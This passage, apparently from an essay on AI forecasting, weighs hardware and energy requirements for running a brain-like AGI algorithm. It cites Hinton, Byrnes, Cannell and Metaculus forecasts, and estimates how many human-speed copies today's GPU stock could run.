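Some researchers go further than Cannell and treat new or much cheaper hardware as a precondition. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, argued in 2022 that running a network with a trillion weights on a few watts might be possible only if the learning algorithm and its analogue hardware were inseparable. But that is a condition for matching the brain's energy use, which an AI company doesn't have to do. Byrnes points out that a machine using 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would cost about $2 an hour in electricity. In 2023 Hinton came to think digital hardware had a great advantage, because identical copies can share what each learns.

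Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made the economic version of the argument in 2023. They listed the steps needed for AGI to transform the economy by 2043, and gave a 16 percent chance to the step requiring that AGI cost less than $25 to run per hour of human-equivalent work. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast was a requirement of 300,000 trillion operations a second, 3,000 times Byrnes's upper limit. Byrnes suspects that the forecasters were imagining today's methods on a larger scale, in which case their forecast wouldn't apply to a more efficient algorithm.

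Existing chips could probably run a few copies even if the pessimists are right about the mismatch. Cannell estimates the brain's capacity at 10 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 125 H100s. Together those GPUs can move about 420 trillion bytes a second, four times what the commenter thinks a human-speed mind requires. A large company has many thousands of GPUs, so it could start using the algorithm at once. But the world's stock of AI chips in January 2026, equivalent to about 15 million H100s, could run only around 120,000 such copies, compared with more than 15 million on Byrnes's estimate.
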